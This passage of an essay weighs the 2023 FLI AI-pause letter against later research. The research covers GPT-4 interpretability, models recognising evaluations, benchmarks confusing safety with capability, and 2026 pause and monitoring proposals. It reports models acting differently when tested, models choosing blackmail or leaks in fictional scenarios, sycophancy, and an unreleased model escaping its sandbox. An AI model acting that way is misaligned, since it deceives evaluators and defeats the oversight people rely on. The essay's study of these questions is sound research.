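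The problem nearly disappears over six months. Belrose's formula gives 2^0.2, or about 15% more computing for the same money. Labs could also stockpile chips while they waited, which might matter more than the price, but they would have only six months' worth, and some of those chips would have gone into larger runs anyway. Hassabis had other objections to the actual proposal. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would have stopped, that China would have had to join in, and that nobody could monitor a pause.

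Competition was a more realistic danger in such a short time, and it did not depend on better chips. The Planned Obsolescence post pointed out that OpenAI may have been the only lab able to train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months. Its rivals could have used the pause to catch up, and OpenAI might then have responded with a larger training run than it had planned.

Stein-Perlman doubted that even a longer pause would produce as large a jump as Belrose feared. The price of computing didn't seem to limit the largest training runs, so cheaper computing might not lead directly to much bigger ones. Existing AI also helps people develop new AI, and a pause would slow that down. He was willing to accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate amount of extra time.

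Belrose's argument about hardware also weakens her argument about research. She noted that better chips would make existing models more capable, because it would be cheaper to have a model draft several answers, compare them and check its own work. Researchers in a long pause could therefore test their ideas on a familiar model, GPT-4, as it gradually became more capable. A six-month pause would have brought only a little of this improvement.

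### What OpenAI found inside GPT-4

Fifteen months after the letter, OpenAI researchers published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), in which they tried to break GPT-4's internal activity down into features that people could recognise. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to represent the first network's activity using only a few features at a time.

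GPT-4 processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the researchers took the list of numbers, x, that the model held about five-sixths of the way through its layers. The autoencoder turns this into a much longer list of candidate features, called latents, keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those few:

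z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z is the list of latents, x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and the W's and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Researchers hope that allowing only a few latents to be active at once will make each one stand for a single recognisable idea.

Large autoencoders tend to develop many dead latents, which no longer respond to any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They changed how the network was initialized and added a training term that reactivated dead latents. Only 7% of latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations.

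When the researchers then replaced the real numbers in GPT-4 with the rebuilt ones, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The features had captured a good deal of what GPT-4 relied on but had also missed a lot. Many features were also hard to interpret, and a large share of the sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not correspond clearly to one idea. The autoencoder also processed only 64 tokens of text at a time, which the team thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

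Gao and colleagues do not discuss the pause, so applying their results to it is an inference. The results suggest that researchers still had more to learn from GPT-4. More than a year after its release, researchers with full access to the model could explain only part of what happened at one layer. They expected that better techniques, more latents and more training data for the autoencoder would help, and none of those requires a stronger language model. They also found that, among smaller models built like GPT-4, the larger ones needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. If that trend continues, each new generation of models will make this kind of interpretability harder, which is a reason to improve the tools before building the next generation.

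The study gives less support to a six-month pause, because it took more than six months to appear and OpenAI did it without pausing. It also could not show whether the features of GPT-4 resemble those of a much stronger model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. If evaluation awareness grows or changes as models get stronger, researchers who study only weaker models could miss the problem.

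*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes from four families. It found that evaluation awareness rose with size along a power law, so each doubling of size multiplied awareness by the same factor. The researchers argued that this would let people forecast the awareness of larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on the forecast. The earlier work had typically covered only one or two sizes in each family, and the newer study found no simple, universal rise within the families it examined. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layers where the signal was clearest did change with size, from late layers in smaller models to early layers in larger ones.

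If awareness follows a reliable curve, researchers can learn about strong models by measuring weak ones, so a pause at GPT-4 would do little to hold them back. Otherwise, they may have to build the stronger model to learn how aware it is, as Belrose would expect. The newer evidence favours Belrose's view, although none of these researchers apply their findings to the pause letter.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied how six models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama-3 families recognise a test. They examined the models' written reasoning, their internal activity and the parts of each prompt that influenced them most. Smaller models relied on the prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation itself. The researchers then tried to suppress this awareness by cleaning up the prompts and, at the same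 time, pushing the models' internal activity away from the signal for a test. On 200 prompts that made models especially aware of being tested, combining the two methods changed their behaviour about 71% of the time on average, more than either method alone.

Someone who studied only the smallest models might have concluded that tidying up the prompts would solve the problem. That supports Belrose's view that safety methods need testing on stronger models. But even the "larger" models in this study were small. The Gemma 3 models had at most 12 billion weights, and Llama-3 8B was far below the GPT-4 threshold. Singh and Chaudhary call the models compact, and a pause based on compute would probably have allowed all of them. Researchers could have found this change in behaviour without anyone training a model beyond GPT-4. Some small models learn partly from the outputs of larger ones, though,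 so a pause might have made newer small models weaker.

Even fairly small models carry internal information that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with between 7 and 49 billion weights, training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. At the best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result doesn't show that the models act on the information.

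These findings are also a problem for supporters of a conditional pause, who want to keep training until tests show danger, partly so that researchers can study stronger models. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, the result meant to trigger the pause becomes less trustworthy when it matters most. Before relying on such a trigger, developers would need tests that models cannot recognise, or ways to suppress that recognition much more than 71% of the time.

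## Whether the letter asked for the right work and enough of it

Even if researchers could have learned a lot from GPT-4, the letter left them and their employers to decide what to work on. A lab could have followed the letter's call to refocus research by making its chatbot more accurate and selling more subscriptions. Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong harms, or doubted that any research done during a pause could meet the letter's standard of safety.

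### What labs would have done instead

Zvi Mowshowitz expected in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) that a six-month pause would have very little effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI would have to stop training GPT-5, if it had started, and Google and Anthropic might have to stop similar runs. But all three could keep gathering data, fine-tuning, improving their methods and building products on existing models. The computing power meant for GPT-5 would presumably go to GPT-4. When training restarted, OpenAI would have almost six months of extra progress to put into the new model, which might be more like a "GPT-5.2".

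This is only a forecast, but it fits the letter's terms, which put no limit on any of that work.

Mowshowitz was happy with the letter anyway. He thought the labs would eventually need to coordinate, and that the biggest obstacle was often doubt that others would cooperate. He expected a short pause to have few downsides and to show that cooperation was possible. He also thought FLI was right to target large training runs, which take a lot of money, time, expertise and specialised equipment, whereas a rogue group could manage most of the other steps alone. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, which was already circulating outside Meta's control. By that reasoning, a pause that also covered product work would have been much harder to enforce.

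The practice was worth something only if the labs actually paused, and they didn't.

### Which of the eight qualities also make a better product

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow a model's general ability. The title means passing off ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Next they found the direction along which the models differed most, called the first principal component or PC₁. Each model i then received a single score:

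Capabilities score_i = (B · PC₁)_i

This component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers ranked the models by their score on it and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare that ranking with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% when two rankings match, about zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and the researchers called anything below 40% low.

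The benchmarks do not use FLI's eight words, so the pairings below are an interpretation. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Quality | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Aligned | MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Aligned | Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
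| Trustworthy | Brier score | Giving high probabilities to right answers | 95.5% |
| Trustworthy | RMS calibration error | Being as confident as its record justifies | 20.1% |
| Safe | MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Loyal | Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For the two measures of trustworthiness, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on a general-knowledge test instead of the capabilities score. The choice of formula matters a lot here. The Brier score rewards a model both for being right and for having the right level of confidence, so it mostly follows accuracy. RMS calibration error measures only whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, for example whether it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

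Scores on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate more closely with general ability than the ability tests do with each other, on average. Both also have a correlation of about 80% with training compute, so a lab could probably raise its scores just by training a larger model. The pause would have prevented labs from doing this with any model beyond GPT-4. They would have had to improve accuracy by other means, such as fine-tuning, but customers would have paid for the improvement either way.

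Sycophancy is different because the more capable models were more sycophantic. If ordinary progress was making models more likely to agree with their users, companies were unlikely to fix the problem by accident, and moving researchers to it could have made a real difference. FLI's list gives sycophancy no priority over accuracy, which companies already had good reason to improve.

These correlations don't show that research on accuracy speeds up AI in general. A team that stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases may improve one product without teaching anyone how to build a stronger model. The correlations also don't cover interpretability or transparency, which concern what people know about a model more than how well it performs.

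### Newer tests of the same question

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behaviour was unsafe. When the researchers gave equal weight to spotting unsafe and harmless records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only the harmless records that a model correctly cleared, the correlation fell to 0.16.

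R-Judge's headline measure, F1, has a worse problem because it gives credit for answering "unsafe" every time. A program that does this gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are actually unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

A model can score as safe without being robust. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was also among the three worst at resisting instructions planted by an attacker, and it classified only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe because it can't do the task.

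Some of the newer results agree with the sycophancy finding. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites the MASK benchmark, on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. This is compatible with the TruthfulQA result, because truthfulness is whether a statement matches the facts and honesty is whether it matches what the model "believes", so a knowledgeable model can still lie.

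Researchers also disagree about whether safety is a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same capability ranked models consistently, but those for the same safety concept did not. *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 37 alignment behaviours and found that they shared a general factor. The results may differ because the second study measured all the behaviours within one framework, while the first compared separately built tests.

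If a pause had ended in September 2023, the judgment of whether GPT-4 had become safer could easily have depended on who chose the test.

### Harms that had already arrived

Some of the letter's angriest critics were people whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written about the dangers of large language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". They replied to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" were "real and present" and came from the people and companies deploying automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

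According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds drew attention away from these. Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

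If the critics were right that the harm comes from deployment, stopping GPT-5 would not have helped anyone GPT-4 was already hurting. The letter's sentence about refocusing AI research stands up to this criticism better than the pause does, because it concerns systems that people were already using and explicitly includes transparency. Still, "fair" is not among the eight qualities it lists, and it doesn't mention how AI companies treat workers.

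The omission of fairness matters because stronger models would probably not have fixed bias by themselves. Ren and colleagues found that scores on their three main bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, between −37.3% and 33.2%, though they caution that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are good. They also describe how Google DeepMind reported results from the wrong version of one benchmark, BBQ, as a measure of safety. The first version asks questions about people in ambiguous situations, where a biased model may fall back on stereotypes. The second version, which Google DeepMind reported, supplies the missing facts. This makes it closer to a reading comprehension test, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

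The letter also covers nearer-term concerns. It mentions propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control of civilisation, and its requests to governments include watermarking, liability for harm, and institutions for handling economic disruption.

Mowshowitz complained about this mixture. He thought that polluted information and lost jobs needed very different remedies from the risk of AI killing everyone, and he wished FLI had kept them apart. He was confident that FLI had combined them on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available step toward dealing with both.

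That defence is stronger for research than for present harms, since the pause would have left every existing product on sale. Methods for finding out why GPT-4 gave an answer could help someone a system had treated unfairly, and might later help researchers catch a stronger model deceiving them. The two camps were competing for money and attention, but they needed some of the same work.

### What would have let training restart

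FLI asked for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" and for research on existing models, but the letter never connects the two requests. Under the letter's terms, a lab could have made GPT-4 much easier to interpret without coming any closer to permission to train GPT-5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, Yudkowsky considered the letter a step in the right direction and was glad others were signing, but thought six months was far too short. MIRI's Nate Soares mainly agreed with Yudkowsky's article but signed anyway.

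The LessWrong commenter who liked the letter's research priorities but wouldn't sign it did not believe that any existing audit or protocol could prove future AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The commenter worried that the companies might pause, agree on some protocols and announce that these met the standard. A signatory who objected that no such protocols existed would then have to explain why they had signed a letter that seemed to promise them within six months.

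Another reader pointed out that the letter says "at least" six months, so it could support an indefinite pause if nobody found adequate protocols. The commenter accepted this, but still refused to sign because of the call for governments to intervene. The correction answers the complaint about the deadline. It also means that the pause, which sounded modest, might never end, and Aguirre later defended the letter in much the same way.

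Mowshowitz feared the same result, because he thought the letter's demand for confidence in a system's positive effects was close to a ban in practice. He would instead have asked for certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no threat to humanity's existence, with public risk assessments before release. His version is stricter about extinction, but it doesn't require anyone to show in advance that a model will be good for the job market.

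Another suggestion on LessWrong was that a capabilities test could meet the standard, even though no alignment test yet could. If a model is too weak to do serious harm, its alignment hardly matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had run a similar test on GPT-4 before its release to check whether it might pose an existential threat. Mowshowitz valued the exercise as practice for later tests but thought it proved little. The final GPT-4 was substantially more capable than the version ARC tested, and OpenAI added plugins less than two weeks after releasing it. To justify more training, a test would have to cover the finished model and the tools people were likely to give it.

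The policy paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a pause based on tests of this kind, and notes that earlier calls for a moratorium had not been linked to them. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey was small, and "sufficiently dangerous" leaves open where to draw the line. But if a pause starts with a failed test, researchers at least know what they have to fix.

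### The conditions people proposed later

FLI was much clearer about the end point in its superintelligence statement of October 2025, which had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The ban has no minimum length, and good research alone could not end it, because the public would also have to agree.

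The statement does not ask for any research, although scientists could hardly reach a consensus without it. The statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so it would apparently let a lab train a model far beyond GPT-4 for a safety experiment, which the 2023 letter would have stopped. But it is hard to know beforehand which training run would go too far. Critics including the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work.

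Ball had joined OpenAI by July 2026, when he and more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for how to do it.

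Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

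The 2026 letter asks for a different kind of research from FLI's 2023 letter, which called for work on improving the models and assumed that someone could verify a pause. The newer letter asks for the means of controlling the pace, and leaves open what safety researchers should do with any time gained. It sets no condition for resuming because it doesn't ask anyone to stop.

Soares thought the 2026 letter was still "softpedaling". He liked its admission that society might need to buy time, but saw little use in security measures against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. A signatory from Google DeepMind who goes by Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

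Delay may also be worth more than it was in 2023. Mowshowitz quotes Nick, a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless. Nick changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents were speeding up the best interpretability and alignment researchers he knew, and now thought an extra six months "might decide how this goes". This is one person's impression, and the same agents speed up capabilities research, so a delay would help most if labs used the agents mainly for safety. Mowshowitz wanted the labs to move resources into safety in any case, because he thought they were all massively underinvesting in it.

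OpenAI then tried something close to what FLI had asked for in 2023. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of a pause in September, also after an escape, so there may have been two pauses or some confusion about the date. OpenAI said that pausing had come "at a real competitive cost", a problem Mowshowitz had hoped practice in coordination would help to solve.

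On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all the leading labs accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

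Their proposal connects safety research to permission to continue more directly than the other texts do. Better monitoring would allow labs to build more capable models, so a lab that wanted to move ahead would have a reason to fund it. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a lab broke the limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can track how capable a model is, but labs would need some other way to show that their safeguards were good enough.

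Whether the limits work could depend on the choice of that second measure. If labs relied on something like MT-Bench, they could raise their safety scores by training the larger models that the limits were supposed to hold back. A test of sycophancy would be harder to pass that way, at least if more capable models still tend to do worse on it.
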